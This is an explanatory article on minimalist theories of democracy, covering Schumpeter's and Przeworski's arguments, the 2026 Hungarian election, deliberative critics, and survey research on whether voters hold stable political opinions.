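# Minimalist and competitive-elite theories of democracy

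## What does a minimalist theory of democracy claim?

Minimalist theories of democracy hold that a country is democratic if its citizens can choose and remove their government in competitive elections, and that democracy means nothing more than this. Minimalists deny that elections carry out a will of the people or bring about a common good. The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter published the best-known minimalist theory in 1942. Its most prominent defender today is the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Opponents of minimalism want democracy to include more, such as equality, justice or public reasoning among citizens.

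The Hungarian election of 12 April 2026 can be read in two very different ways. Voters removed Viktor Orbán, prime minister since 2010, and gave a two-thirds majority in parliament to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, a former member of Orbán's party, Fidesz. Sasipornkarn and Janjevic (2026), in *Hungary election*, collected the reactions. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote that "Hungary has decided", and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced that the country had "chosen Europe". Both spoke of Hungary as a single agent that had made a decision. Orbán said that he had congratulated the winning party and that his side would now serve the country from opposition, an account in which one team of rulers had replaced another.

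Defending the grander description requires knowing what Hungarians meant by their votes, which is hard to establish. According to D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a pro-democracy group's review of the new government's first hundred days, Tisza won 55.3 percent of the vote on a turnout of 79 percent, or about 44 percent of the electorate. Its voters included longtime opponents of Orbán, former non-voters and disappointed Fidesz supporters. Several opposition parties had stayed out of the race to concentrate the vote against him. DW's *EU applauds Hungary's election result* (2026) reported that Magyar shared Orbán's hard line on immigration and did not intend to implement the European Union's new migration pact, so it is unclear whether Hungary had chosen Europe on that point. The vote count and Orbán's concession were enough to confirm that one team had replaced another.

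### The definitions

Schumpeter defined the democratic method as an institutional arrangement for reaching political decisions in which individuals gain the power to make them "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". He reached this definition by reversing an older view, which he attributed to eighteenth-century philosophy and called the classical doctrine. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described it as the view that the people decide issues themselves by electing representatives who meet to carry out their will and so realize the common good. In this view, deciding the issues comes first and choosing the representatives is only a means. Schumpeter did not believe in a common good or a will of the people, and in the next chapter he proposed reversing the order, so that the people produce a government,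 which then decides the issues.

Schumpeter's test for democracy does not consider whether people are content with their government, as one of his examples shows. In the England of his day, the monarch appointed the ministers but in practice had to choose the people parliament would have elected, so England qualified. He contrasted this with a country whose monarch really does appoint and dismiss ministers at will, alongside an elected parliament with all its other usual powers. Even if the voters loved this monarch and would reject any proposal for change, Schumpeter would not call the country a democracy, because it had no way for a rival to compete for the supreme office.

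The definition also covers removing governments. Schumpeter explained that by producing a government he also meant evicting one, and that electorates normally control their leaders only by refusing to reelect them. Przeworski gave removal more prominence, and in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024) he counts a regime as democratic "if and only if people are free to choose, including to remove, governments".

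Both men meant a good deal by a free choice. Schumpeter meant free competition for a free vote, and he expected that where anyone may stand for office, there will normally be considerable freedom of discussion and of the press. Przeworski borrows a longer list from the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg: the civil and political rights that people use in elections, neutral electoral machinery, and laws that are stable, predictable and public. He concedes that a conception with such prerequisites is "not so 'minimal'".

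The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Schumpeter compared political competition with market competition, which is hardly ever perfect and never wholly absent, and he accepted that democracy shades gradually into autocracy. In an example from Przeworski, Silvio Berlusconi in Italy in 2006 and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey in 2014 made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote. Both spoke of extending political rights, and both obviously hoped to gain votes, though only Erdoğan's plan worked and Berlusconi's backfired. Przeworski thinks that neither the motive nor the result settles whether either measure was an attack on free elections.

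### Minimalist and maximalist conceptions

Przeworski calls the rival family of views maximalist. On a maximalist conception, democracy is a method for realizing values that lie outside the method, and a system that elects its governments but fails to realize those values is not fully a democracy, or not one at all. He lists representation, accountability, equality, participation, justice, dignity, rationality and security among the values that people have attached to the word "democracy".

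He then points out that the more values people attach to democracy, the fewer democracies they will find. Each added value is another condition that a country must meet, so it can shorten the list of countries that qualify but never lengthen it. This is not by itself an objection to maximalism. If justice really is part of democracy, then democracies may be rare, and a definition that counts many countries as democracies is too broad.

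Przeworski's main argument is that people have different lists of what democracy requires, which is why he writes of "maximalisms" in the plural, and someone has to decide which list prevails. He mentions a French immigration law that he considers racist and that more than 70 percent of survey respondents supported. He also mentions the Polish Law and Justice party's policies against abortion and gay rights, which a government chosen in reasonably free elections carried out. He finds the French law repulsive but doubts that it should be called "antidemocratic", since voters remained free to throw out the legislators who passed it. Vladimir Putin's measures to make his own removal impossible do fail the minimalist test, however popular he may be.

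A maximalist can answer that constitutions already contain agreed values. The preamble to India's constitution, for example, promises justice, liberty, equality and fraternity, and a temporary majority may not simply override a constitution. Przeworski grants that a majority's decision can be democratic and still unconstitutional. But courts may not rule, or a government may have packed them, and then the dispute over values returns with no impartial body to settle it.

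Przeworski's evidence that the thinner conception has practical uses comes from Poland. Law and Justice won the 2019 election with 43.6 percent of the vote. In 2023 it lost to a coalition of opposition parties that disagreed about abortion but had agreed not to fight over it until they had won. They could unite on keeping elections free while each promised its own voters to pursue their values afterwards. This is one case, and Przeworski presents it as a lesson rather than a law. People also dispute how free a press must be, or how neutral an electoral commission, before an election counts as free, and those are partly disputes about values. Minimalism leaves fewer such disputes inside the definition of democracy but does not remove them all.

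### Counting preferences and giving reasons

Many critics of minimalism come from a school that classifies theories of democracy differently. Aggregation means combining many people's preferences or votes into one result by a fixed rule. If 55 of 100 citizens want a bridge and 45 want a tunnel, majority rule produces a decision to build the bridge. Aggregative theories, as described in an interview in The Hedgehog Review (2001), tend to take preferences as given and turn them into collective decisions through voting or bargaining. The decision to build the bridge does not depend on why the 55 want it or whether they would still want it if they knew the cost.

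Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate when it results from free reasoning among equals, or could survive it. The classic statement is Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes Cohen's description of an association whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Miller (2003), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, describes the goal as an agreed judgement on policy rather than a sum of individual preferences.

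Deliberative democrats accept that voting is needed, since discussion often ends with people still divided, but they argue that counting votes is not enough. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* uses the decision to go to war as its example. On this view, citizens who impose such a decision on others owe them reasons that they can understand and assess, and if the government's main reason proves false or deceptive, majority support does not repair the wrong. Deliberative democrats therefore treat vote-counting as a baseline that nearly everyone accepts, and try to show what reasoning adds to it. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, reports wide agreement among normative political theorists that democratic decision-making cannot be reduced to voting alone, while formal theorists have concentrated on aggregation.

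In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski accepts that discussion can illuminate a decision and guide the officials who apply it, but argues that it can also harden the views of both sides. If people still disagree once the arguments run out, some of them will have to act against their own reasons, and the number of votes authorizes the government to make them do so. If 45 people vote for a tunnel and a majority votes for a bridge, the 45 will pay taxes for the bridge because they lost. A deliberative democrat can accept this as an account of what happens and still insist that the losers deserved a better explanation than that they were outnumbered.

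### Two reasons to count votes

A society can count votes to measure what its people want, or only to settle who governs. Deliberative critics often treat aggregation as one position, without separating these purposes. Minimalists count votes only to settle who governs, much as players count goals to settle who has won a match and not to measure what the two teams jointly wanted.

The two purposes call for different standards. An election meant as a measurement should be accurate, so it is open to complaint when the voting rule magnifies a small lead or when two reasonable rules give different results from the same ballots. An election meant to settle who governs needs rules that people know in advance, a clear result, and losers who leave office and can compete again. Fraud can be condemned for different reasons under each standard, because it falsifies the measurement and also robs citizens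 of the power to remove their rulers.

Schumpeter applied this view to an old argument for proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. Its supporters observe that simple majorities distort the people's will. Schumpeter agreed, writing that what a majority wants is "the will of the majority and not the will of 'the people'". But if a vote is the acceptance of a leader, the democratic principle requires only that power go to whoever has more support than any rival. The argument for proportional representation then no longer holds, though one might still prefer the system for other reasons.

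In Hungary, Tisza won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, or 71 percent. Its seat share exceeded its vote share by nearly sixteen points, but the election settled who would govern, since Tisza had plainly won. A minimalist could still worry about a majority this large, even if it matched the vote, because two thirds of the seats are enough to amend the constitution, and a government might use that power to make itself harder to remove.

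A minimalist can still accept that votes carry information. Przeworski argues that everyone can learn from an election who would resist the government and over what, and that rulers can therefore see which limits they would be unwise to cross. He denies that this information adds up to a single collective will that a government could obey.

### Definition, description and value

Arguments about minimalism often go wrong because people use the word for three different claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

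A minimalist theory includes a definition of democracy, which determines which regimes count as democracies. The definition is a tool, to be judged by whether people can apply it and whether it groups together regimes worth grouping. Schumpeter defined democracy by a procedure because observers can usually verify whether a country follows one. He argued that serving the people's good doesn't distinguish democracies, since governments of all kinds have at times done so.

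A minimalist theory also describes how democracies work. In Schumpeter's description, leaders take the initiative. The wishes of a group, such as unemployed people who want benefits, may lie dormant for decades until a politician adds them to an electoral offer. In his view, much of what passes for public opinion is a "manufactured will" that politicians and interest groups create and then claim to obey. Evidence could refute this description. Someone could accept Schumpeter's definition of democracy and still find that voters steer policy quite closely.

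Finally, a minimalist theory includes a judgment of what makes democracy valuable, and Schumpeter and Przeworski disagree about this. Schumpeter thought that the democratic method need not bring more individual freedom than another method would, and that even ardent democrats value democracy mainly for what they expect it to deliver. Przeworski thinks it is valuable in itself that citizens can collectively choose who governs them. He also argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that elections let a society handle its conflicts without bloodshed. He wrote in 1999 that democracy in the minimal sense would be worth defending even if nobody could improve it.

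The same essay examines how these claims are confused in slogans that begin "unless democracy is x" and end with a warning. The speaker may mean that a system without x does not deserve to be called a democracy, which is a value judgment often presented as a definition. Or the speaker may mean that elections will not survive without x, which is a prediction. A minimalist rejects economic equality, for example, as part of the definition but can still believe that elections will not survive without it. Przeworski holds that elections alone do not sustain democracy, and in 2024 he blamed the influence of money for much of the public's dissatisfaction with representative institutions and called for reform. He admits that the claims are not fully separate, because every definition of democracy has normative connotations when calling a country a democracy praises it.

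### From Schumpeter to Przeworski

Przeworski (2017), in *A Conceptual History of Political Regimes*, traces this line of thought back before Schumpeter to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who argued in the 1920s that the will a parliament forms is not the will of the people. After Schumpeter, the economist Anthony Downs defined a party in 1957 as a team seeking to win control of government through elections. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio later answered the worry that this makes democracy just another form of elite rule by distinguishing elites that propose themselves from elites that impose themselves. In the 1980s the American political scientist William Riker drew a minimalist conclusion from the mathematics of voting, which he took to show that no election can be trusted to reveal what the people want. Przeworski has defended his own version since the 1990s. In 2026, shortly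 after Orbán's defeat, he told Gultasli, in *Professor Przeworski*, that people have always expected different things of democracy, some freedom and others equality, and that elections are how they resolve such conflicts, at least for a time.

The three main theorists reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Schumpeter doubted that there was a common good or that most voters had definite political wills of their own. Riker doubted the methods for combining their votes, and Przeworski starts from the fact that people's interests and values conflict. Proof that voters do have definite political wills would therefore seriously weaken Schumpeter's theory but barely affect Przeworski's.

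## Why did Schumpeter deny a common good and a will of the people?

Schumpeter thought that even well-informed citizens who knew exactly what they wanted would have no common good to discover, and that the decisions they reached together might please none of them. He is best remembered for his low opinion of voters, but he made this argument in the opening parts of *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, before he turned to psychology.

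### The doctrine he attacked

The classical doctrine, as Schumpeter stated it, assumes that there is a common good, which is simple to define and which any normal person can come to see through rational argument. Anyone who fails to see it must be ignorant, stupid or moved by an anti-social interest. The common good also implies a definite answer to every political question, so that each law is plainly good or bad. All reasonable people therefore want the same thing, which is the will of the people. An honest opposition can disagree with the government only about how fast to pursue it.

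On this view, representatives play a modest role. Consulting every citizen on every issue would be inconvenient, so the people decide the most important questions themselves, perhaps by referendum, and elect a parliament to handle the rest. Some tasks need specialists, who serve the people's will as a doctor serves a patient's will to get well. The comparison holds because doctor and patient agree on the aim and the patient trusts the doctor about the means, but Schumpeter denied that citizens agree on either the aims or the means of policy.

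Schumpeter granted that if these assumptions were true, few people would consider any other form of government. But he regarded them as statements of fact that had to be proved, and he thought it much easier to disprove them.

### From disagreement to the loss of the general will

Schumpeter first argued that people disagree about aims. He thought this was a bigger problem than selfishness, because even people who sincerely want the common good mean different things by it. Some Americans of his day wanted their country to arm itself and fight for what it thought right all over the globe. Others thought it could serve humanity only by working out its own problems. He believed that such people differ over ultimate values, which are "beyond the range of mere logic", and that a compromise between them would only "maim and degrade" what each side stood for.

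The example does not quite prove that some differences are beyond argument. Much of the American quarrel was about facts, such as what would happen if the country stayed out of the war, and people can change their minds when they learn new facts. The example would prove the point only if the two sides had agreed on every fact and still disagreed about what to do. Such disagreements surely happen, but Schumpeter mostly asserted this rather than showing it.

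He then argued that even if everyone accepted a single aim, such as the greatest possible economic satisfaction, they would still disagree about particular policies. They would have to weigh present satisfactions against future ones, and they could still quarrel over socialism and capitalism. Everyone might want health, he wrote, "yet people would still disagree on vaccination and vasectomy". Evidence can settle some of these disputes, such as whether a vaccine prevents a disease, but not whether the state may compel vaccination, because those who object care about things besides health. Even when evidence can settle a dispute, it often doesn't do so before a government has to act. Schumpeter thought that the utilitarians, who judged policies by the happiness they produced, had missed the problem because they never seriously considered any large change in their economic system.

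From these two points he concluded that the general will disappears. In the version he attributed to the utilitarians, this will comes from the wills of individuals, not from a national soul. Individual wills differ, so they can form one will only if discussion draws them toward a single point, which was supposed to be the common good. The common good was also supposed to give the people's will its moral authority, since a will directed at the good deserves respect. Without a common good, the general will has neither unity nor authority. The inference is sound, but it applies only to a will defined by reference to the common good. Schumpeter acknowledged this and went on to consider another kind of will.

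### A will made from actual opinions

A "more realistic" will of the people would start from what citizens actually want and would be whatever emerges once their opinions have passed through campaigns, lobbying and votes. Schumpeter accepted that a kind of public opinion emerges this way, but he thought it misleading to call it the will of the people, because people would then credit it with the moral standing of the original idea. The outcome, he wrote, "lacks not only rational unity but also rational sanction".

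A set of decisions has rational unity if together they make sense as the pursuit of a definite end. Suppose a parliament subsidizes tobacco growers in March because farmers pressed for it, then pays for an anti-smoking campaign in June because doctors did. A political scientist can explain both votes, but nobody was pursuing a policy on tobacco. Schumpeter claimed that the results of democratic politics usually lack rational unity and have it only by chance. Riker later put a related complaint in mathematical form, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

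Rational sanction is a good reason to treat the result as morally authoritative. Believers in the classical doctrine had one, because they thought the people's will coincided with the good. Someone who gives up that belief has to say that the outcome, whatever it is, deserves respect because of how people reached it. Schumpeter found this position hard to hold. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage Harper's reprinted in *Schumpeter–Standing for Convictions in a Democracy* (2010), he wrote that rational allegiance to democracy presupposes conditions in which democracy can be expected "to work in ways we approve".

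The choice Schumpeter offered was too stark. People accept the verdict of a fair trial even when they suspect it is wrong, partly because fair trials usually get things right and partly because the accused had a proper hearing. They don't need to believe that every verdict is correct, or to respect trials regardless of their results. People can respect elections in the same qualified way.

Schumpeter argued that even if all citizens had definite opinions, the resulting decisions might not be what they wanted. On a question of amount, such as how much to spend on unemployment relief when everybody favors some, a vote may well produce a fair compromise. But on a question of kind, such as whether to persecute heretics or whether to go to war, the result may be "equally distasteful to all the people". If half the country wants all-out war and the other half wants peace, politicians may settle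 on a limited war that both halves dislike.

### Napoleon's religious settlement

Schumpeter's main historical example is the religious settlement that Napoleon imposed on France in 1801 and 1802. Napoleon was then First Consul, and Schumpeter described his rule as a military dictatorship. The revolution had left the Catholic Church's affairs in chaos. Napoleon made a concordat, or treaty, with the pope and followed it with the "organic articles", which allowed some religious freedom while firmly upholding the state's authority. He also reorganized the French church and its finances. Schumpeter thought that if a people has ever wanted something definite, the French wanted this, and he cited the regime's almost universal popularity as evidence.

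Schumpeter could not see how a vote would have produced Napoleon's agreement with the church. The church still had many opponents, and neither they nor their leaders could have conceded so much. Angry Catholics were gaining strength and could not have stopped where Napoleon did, and the pope would have had no reason to give way to a government that depended on them. The peasants wanted their priests and processions back but feared that powerful bishops would threaten the revolution's land settlement. Schumpeter expected a democratic decision to end in deadlock or endless struggle. Napoleon succeeded because all these groups were willing to accept from him an arrangement they could never have proposed themselves.

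The example separates government for the people from government by the people. Schumpeter judged government for the people by whether its results satisfy the people at large in the long run. In government by the people, they decide the issues themselves. According to the classical doctrine, government by the people is also government for the people, because people who know their own good and act on it will obtain it. If a dictator satisfied the French where a vote would have failed, then a government can be for the people without being by the people, and Schumpeter concluded that government by the people "would often fail" the test.

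A single case can refute the claim that only popular decisions serve the people, but it cannot show how often popular decisions fail. Schumpeter wrote that the case was not isolated, but the other examples he mentioned also came from Napoleon's rule. He also conceded that Napoleon tried to give people what they wanted only where his foreign policy and the interests of his dynasty were not involved. These exceptions are large because Napoleon spent so much of his reign at war.

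Even the single case depends on judgments that are hard to check. People living under a dictatorship have reasons to hide their objections, and a regime can be popular for reasons unrelated to its church policy. Nobody knows what a freely elected assembly would have done. Its members might have compromised if they all preferred Napoleon's terms to continued chaos. Schumpeter would answer that elected leaders depend on followers who punish concessions, and he noted that even the cowed legislature of the time failed to support Napoleon's policy. This answer is plausible but speculative.

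The example is also a weak objection to democracy as Schumpeter himself defined it, because an elected prime minister with a secure majority could impose a settlement on groups that would never have agreed to propose it.

### What he did not deny

Schumpeter thought that citizens have no definite will on most issues, and that where a popular will does exist, politicians and interest groups have often manufactured it. Readers sometimes take him to mean that a popular will never exists, or that the phrase is meaningless, but Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, shows that he cannot have meant either. Schumpeter thought that the French had wanted a settlement like Napoleon's, and he wrote that politicians can create the will of the people, which would be impossible if there never were one.

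Schumpeter described places where the classical doctrine roughly fits the facts. One was Switzerland, which he pictured as a peasant society with no great capitalist industry apart from hotels and banks, and with public problems so simple and stable that an overwhelming majority could understand them and agree. He added that the doctrine fits Switzerland only because there are no great decisions to make there. Another was the United States before the First World War, when most people were busy exploiting the country's economic possibilities and cared little about politics, with the Civil War as the disastrous exception. His denial was therefore a claim about divided societies with serious choices to make, and evidence could count for or against it.

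### Did anyone hold the classical doctrine?

Schumpeter attributed the doctrine to the eighteenth century and to the utilitarians without quoting anyone who had stated all of it. Ingham reports general agreement that his target is largely mythical, a mixture of Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Pateman (1970), in *Participation and Democratic Theory*, called the idea of a single classical theory a "myth" because theorists of participation differed so much from theorists of representative government. The political theorist John Plamenatz, whom Cherneski (2013) quotes in *An Unacknowledged Adversary*, wrote that Schumpeter was attacking a dead horse that had never been alive.

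The classical doctrine that Schumpeter attacked shares Rousseau's aim of carrying out the general will, but it relies on an elected parliament, which Rousseau rejected as a means to that end. *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of his *The Social Contract* (1762), argues that a people can hand over its power but not its will. The early advocates of elected government did not think of it as democracy and avoided that name for it. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Democracy* (2024) cites the *Federalist Papers* in 1787 and James Mill in 1819 as examples. His *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025) dates the purely electoral sense of the word to the middle of the nineteenth century.

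Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, guesses how the two came together. Rousseau wanted each citizen to recognize the general will as his own, and he held that a citizen who lost a properly conducted vote had been mistaken about what the general will was. People who found this incredible could say instead that the people as a body rule themselves whenever the majority rules, even through representatives. Pettit thinks this weaker idea, which goes against what Rousseau intended, may lie behind the classical doctrine.

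Schumpeter could also reply that he was describing a popular creed rather than a philosopher's system. He wrote that the doctrine survived in people's hearts and in the official language of governments, helped by religious belief, by national histories such as that of the United States, and by politicians who liked to crush opponents in the people's name. Merz's "Hungary has decided" is an example of this official language. But few people who talk this way would defend a common good that answers every political question, and Cherneski reports that David Miller also doubted whether the doctrine matched popular beliefs.

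In an unpublished working paper, Cherneski proposes that Schumpeter was arguing against a contemporary, Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who was his colleague at Bonn from 1925 to 1928 and later joined the Nazi party. In 1926 Schmitt cited Rousseau for the view that a true democratic state exists only where the people are so alike that they are essentially unanimous, and he called the definition behind this view "classical". He was answering a critical review in a journal that Schumpeter helped to edit. Schumpeter corresponded with Schmitt and encouraged him to publish in the same journal. If Cherneski is right, Schumpeter's attack on the common will was partly a defense of party competition against a man who wanted to do without it. Other scholars draw the opposite lesson from the friendship, including William Scheuerman, who thinks it strengthened Schumpeter's own antidemocratic leanings.

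Cherneski's evidence makes it likely that Schumpeter knew Schmitt's argument, but it does not show that he was answering it in 1942. Schmitt's doctrine also differs in important ways from the classical doctrine that Schumpeter attacked. Schmitt denied that even the unanimous opinion of a hundred million private persons was the will of the people, and he thought that a crowd's acclamation could express that will at least as well as counting votes. In the classical doctrine, the people's will comes from individuals who reason their way to agreement and then elect representatives. Schumpeter wrote that the utilitarians had no notion of a "semi-mystic entity endowed with a will of its own", which is a fair description of Schmitt's idea of a people. Cherneski accepts that Schmitt was not the only target.

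If the doctrine is a composite, refuting it does not refute Rousseau, whose citizens never delegated their will, or someone who wants elections only as a protection against bad rulers and so needs no common will. But Schumpeter's objections also apply to people who hold only part of the doctrine. Anyone who believes that argument can bring all citizens to one view of the good has to deal with conflicts of ultimate values, and anyone who believes that a shared aim settles policy has to deal with disputes like the one over vaccination. Pettit, in *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017), describes the doctrine as put together from several earlier ideas but still finds the criticism of its central ideals persuasive. Ingham adds that Schumpeter spends only a few paragraphs on the mythical target before turning to the will made from actual opinions. Many people believe in that kind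 of will, including anyone who reads an election result as a statement of what the country wants.

### Shared interests among people who disagree

Deep disagreement does not show that people have no common good at all. Schumpeter denied that there is a "uniquely determined" common good that everyone could be brought to accept, and he defined the common good so that it must answer every political question. A single dispute that cannot be resolved by argument is enough to refute so strong an idea, but a weaker one is harder to refute. Rousseau started from the fact that interests clash, and he called what those interests have in common the social tie, without which no society could exist. Pettit proposes a common good that rules out some policies without selecting a single best one.

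Schumpeter's French example fits the weaker idea well. Suppose that one camp would most like to suppress the church and the other would most like to restore all its powers. Each ranks Napoleon's settlement second, the other camp's victory third and civil war last. They disagree about which of the three peaceful outcomes is best, but both are better off under any of them than in a civil war, so peace is a good they share. Schumpeter's own account suggests this, since he wrote that one of the most pressing needs of the time was a settlement to "bring peace to millions of hearts".

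This shared interest would not have settled what a government should do about the bishops. Each camp could still hold out for the peace it liked best, and a believer who thinks that heresy damns people may prefer war to toleration. A common good of this kind rules out some disasters but leaves most ordinary policy open. It is therefore too limited to support the classical doctrine, in which representatives carry out a will that the people already have. Schumpeter's argument succeeds on that point. He went too far only if he meant that divided citizens have no common interests for a government to serve. Later in the book he relied on some common ground himself, when he wrote that democracy works to full advantage only if practically all the interests that matter are loyal to the country and to the basic structure of its society.

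## Do voters hold political opinions of their own?

Schumpeter's argument about Napoleon's settlement assumed that the French knew what they wanted, but he dropped that assumption in the third part of *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*. He wrote that the citizens' will must exist before it can count for something in politics. Citizens would need definite wishes and the ability to judge facts and draw sensible conclusions from them, independently of pressure groups and propaganda. He thought that most people fell well short of this in national politics. He said that only a laborious weighing of conflicting evidence could settle the matter, but he relied mostly on everyday observation. Researchers gathered most of the systematic evidence later.

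### Why people reason better about bridge than about politics

Schumpeter took some of his pessimism from Gustave Le Bon, a French writer who described how excited people in a crowd lose their moral restraint and their ability to think. Schumpeter conceded that Le Bon had exaggerated and relied on a narrow set of facts, but he thought milder forms of the same behavior appear in parliaments and committees, and among newspaper readers and radio listeners who never meet.

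Schumpeter's comparison with shopping is more useful. Economists had begun to notice that consumers' wants are vaguer than the textbooks supposed and that advertising sways them. But he argued that people who buy shoes year after year learn what they want from a pair, and he rejected the claim that advertisers can easily fool housewives about food or household goods.

Schumpeter thought that people learn to reason when they feel the results of their choices, and that they reason worse about subjects further from daily life. Most people have fairly definite wishes about their families, work and neighborhoods, and a grocer can hold a defensible view about street cleaning. On national questions that directly affect their income, such as tariffs, voters respond promptly and rationally, but only to short-run gains, and Schumpeter called them bad and even corrupt judges of such questions. On most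 other national and international questions, he thought, people lose their sense of reality. He described the private citizen as a member of "an unworkable committee, the committee of the whole nation", who puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge.

A bridge player has a definite task and fixed rules, can tell success from failure, and immediately suffers the consequences of mistakes that everyone at the table can trace to the player who made them. A voter who backs a foolish tariff may wait years for the damage and cannot easily separate it from everything else that happens to the economy. The voter would also almost certainly have faced the same tariff after voting the other way. The comparison is therefore about circumstances rather than intelligence. Schumpeter thought educated people's political ignorance was, if anything, more shocking than other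 people's, and gave the example of a lawyer who masters every fact in a brief but reads the political news carelessly.

Prisching (1995), in *The Limited Rationality of Democracy*, calls Schumpeter the founder of "irrational choice theory". But much of the bridge argument holds even if voters are rational. A sensible person who knows that one ballot will almost never decide an election has little reason to study tariffs. Schumpeter also made a stronger claim, that the typical citizen "becomes a primitive again" on entering politics and gives in to prejudice or bursts of generous indignation. The bridge argument doesn't support this claim, because it only explains why people fail to learn about politics, and ignorant people aren't necessarily childish.

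### Manufactured will

Schumpeter thought that politicians, business interests and idealists with a cause can manufacture a popular will because most people's own wishes are vague. Like advertisers, these groups repeat assertions, build pleasant associations and avoid arguments that might prompt the public to think critically.

Schumpeter thought experience corrects commercial advertising far better than it corrects political persuasion. A picture of the prettiest girl in the world cannot keep up the sales of a bad cigarette, because smokers try it and stop buying it. The public cannot try out a war at moderate cost, and even after a policy has run its course, people find its effects hard to interpret. But experience may teach consumers little too. Smokers in 1942 could tell that a cigarette tasted bad, but not that smoking could give them lung cancer. Schumpeter knew that experience has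 such limits, and pointed out that until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did next to nothing to keep smallpox patients away from other people, although the facts about infection now seem obvious.

The difference is also one of degree, because voters notice inflation, unemployment and lost wars, and a politician's rivals are eager to point them out. Schumpeter accepted Lincoln's saying that nobody can fool all the people all the time, but he replied that history is a succession of short runs, in which leaders can take a country step by step into something its people never wanted.

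Schumpeter admitted that genuine and manufactured wishes are hard to tell apart. He counted the desire for shoes as a genuine want even though shoemakers may have helped to create it, so an outside origin cannot be enough to make a wish manufactured. His examples suggest that a wish becomes a person's own when they have had the chance to test it against experience, a chance voters seldom get.

Schumpeter also moved freely between three claims that need different evidence: that people have no opinion about an issue such as a tariff, that their opinions change from month to month, and that they hold firm opinions supplied by politicians. If most people have no opinion, a government has nothing to carry out. If their opinions keep changing, the instructions a government receives depend on when it asks. If politicians supplied the opinions, a government that carries them out may only be following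 politicians' own views. Researchers can detect changing opinions by asking the same people the same question twice, but this method would miss the supplied opinions of a loyal partisan who has repeated one party's slogans for thirty years, because that person's answers never change.

### Asking the same people twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published the study that began the modern argument. He used a survey in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65 percent of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

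Converse also found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their second-interview answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. The pattern suggested that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This description fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion about that. But he thought different people had opinions on different issues, so someone with no real opinion on foreign aid might still have firm views on race.

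Other researchers blamed the survey questions for the instability. Someone with a steady but moderate view of welfare might read a vague question one way in spring and another in fall. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) review this dispute in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce all the instability Converse had seen. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that random errors would tend to cancel out. The averages were much steadier than the single answers, and they concluded that most people do have stable opinions, at least on broad subjects. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) also argue in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* that scholars have overstated the public's instability.

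But averaging cancels random variation from any source. It steadies the answers of people who misread the questions, and also of people who lean only slightly one way and otherwise guess. To separate these explanations, Freeder and colleagues looked at whether people knew where the parties or candidates stood. They reasoned that if bad questions were the main problem, averaging should produce stable views in people with and without this knowledge.

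Researchers used four economic questions from an American survey of 1972 and 1976 and measured stability by the correlation between people's views in the two years. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier views predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 that they did not help at all. Averaging the four questions instead of using one raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.61. With averaging, it was 0.88 among people who had placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues in both years, but only 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. Other American and British surveys showed a similar gap.

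In the same survey, general political knowledge made less difference than knowing the candidates' positions. The correlation rose only from 0.57 among the least knowledgeable fifth to 0.67 among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that people who know the candidates' positions are not simply better at understanding survey questions. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues, compared with roughly 40 to 60 percent of people in Britain in the 1990s. Even people who could not place the parties had moderately stable views on a few subjects, such as abortion.

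The two sides of this dispute disagree less than they seem to. A person can lean steadily toward more government help for the poor without having a settled view on any particular bill. Schumpeter's doubt that voters have definite wills holds up fairly well for particular policies, and a government would need to know voters' views on those policies to carry out the people's will. But he was wrong if he meant that most citizens have only vague impulses and slogans.

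### Blaming presidents for sharks

Voters with unstable opinions about policy could still judge results well, by removing governments under which life gets worse. Schumpeter doubted that voters could tell what had caused those results. Achen and the political scientist Larry Bartels later argued that voters punish governments for bad luck. Marginal Revolution's *Blind Retrospection Electoral Responses To Drought, Flu, and Shark Attacks* (2012) reproduces the summary of an early version of their work, which reported that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks.

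Sharks attacked swimmers off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, a few months before President Woodrow Wilson stood for reelection. Achen spent a month comparing the returns from small coastal towns with those from earlier elections, according to Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016). He and Bartels, whose 2016 book made the case famous, estimated that the attacks reduced Wilson's vote share by more than three percentage points in the affected counties, as Salon (2022) reports. In a passage quoted by the history website Bunk, they put the loss in the beach communities at about ten points.

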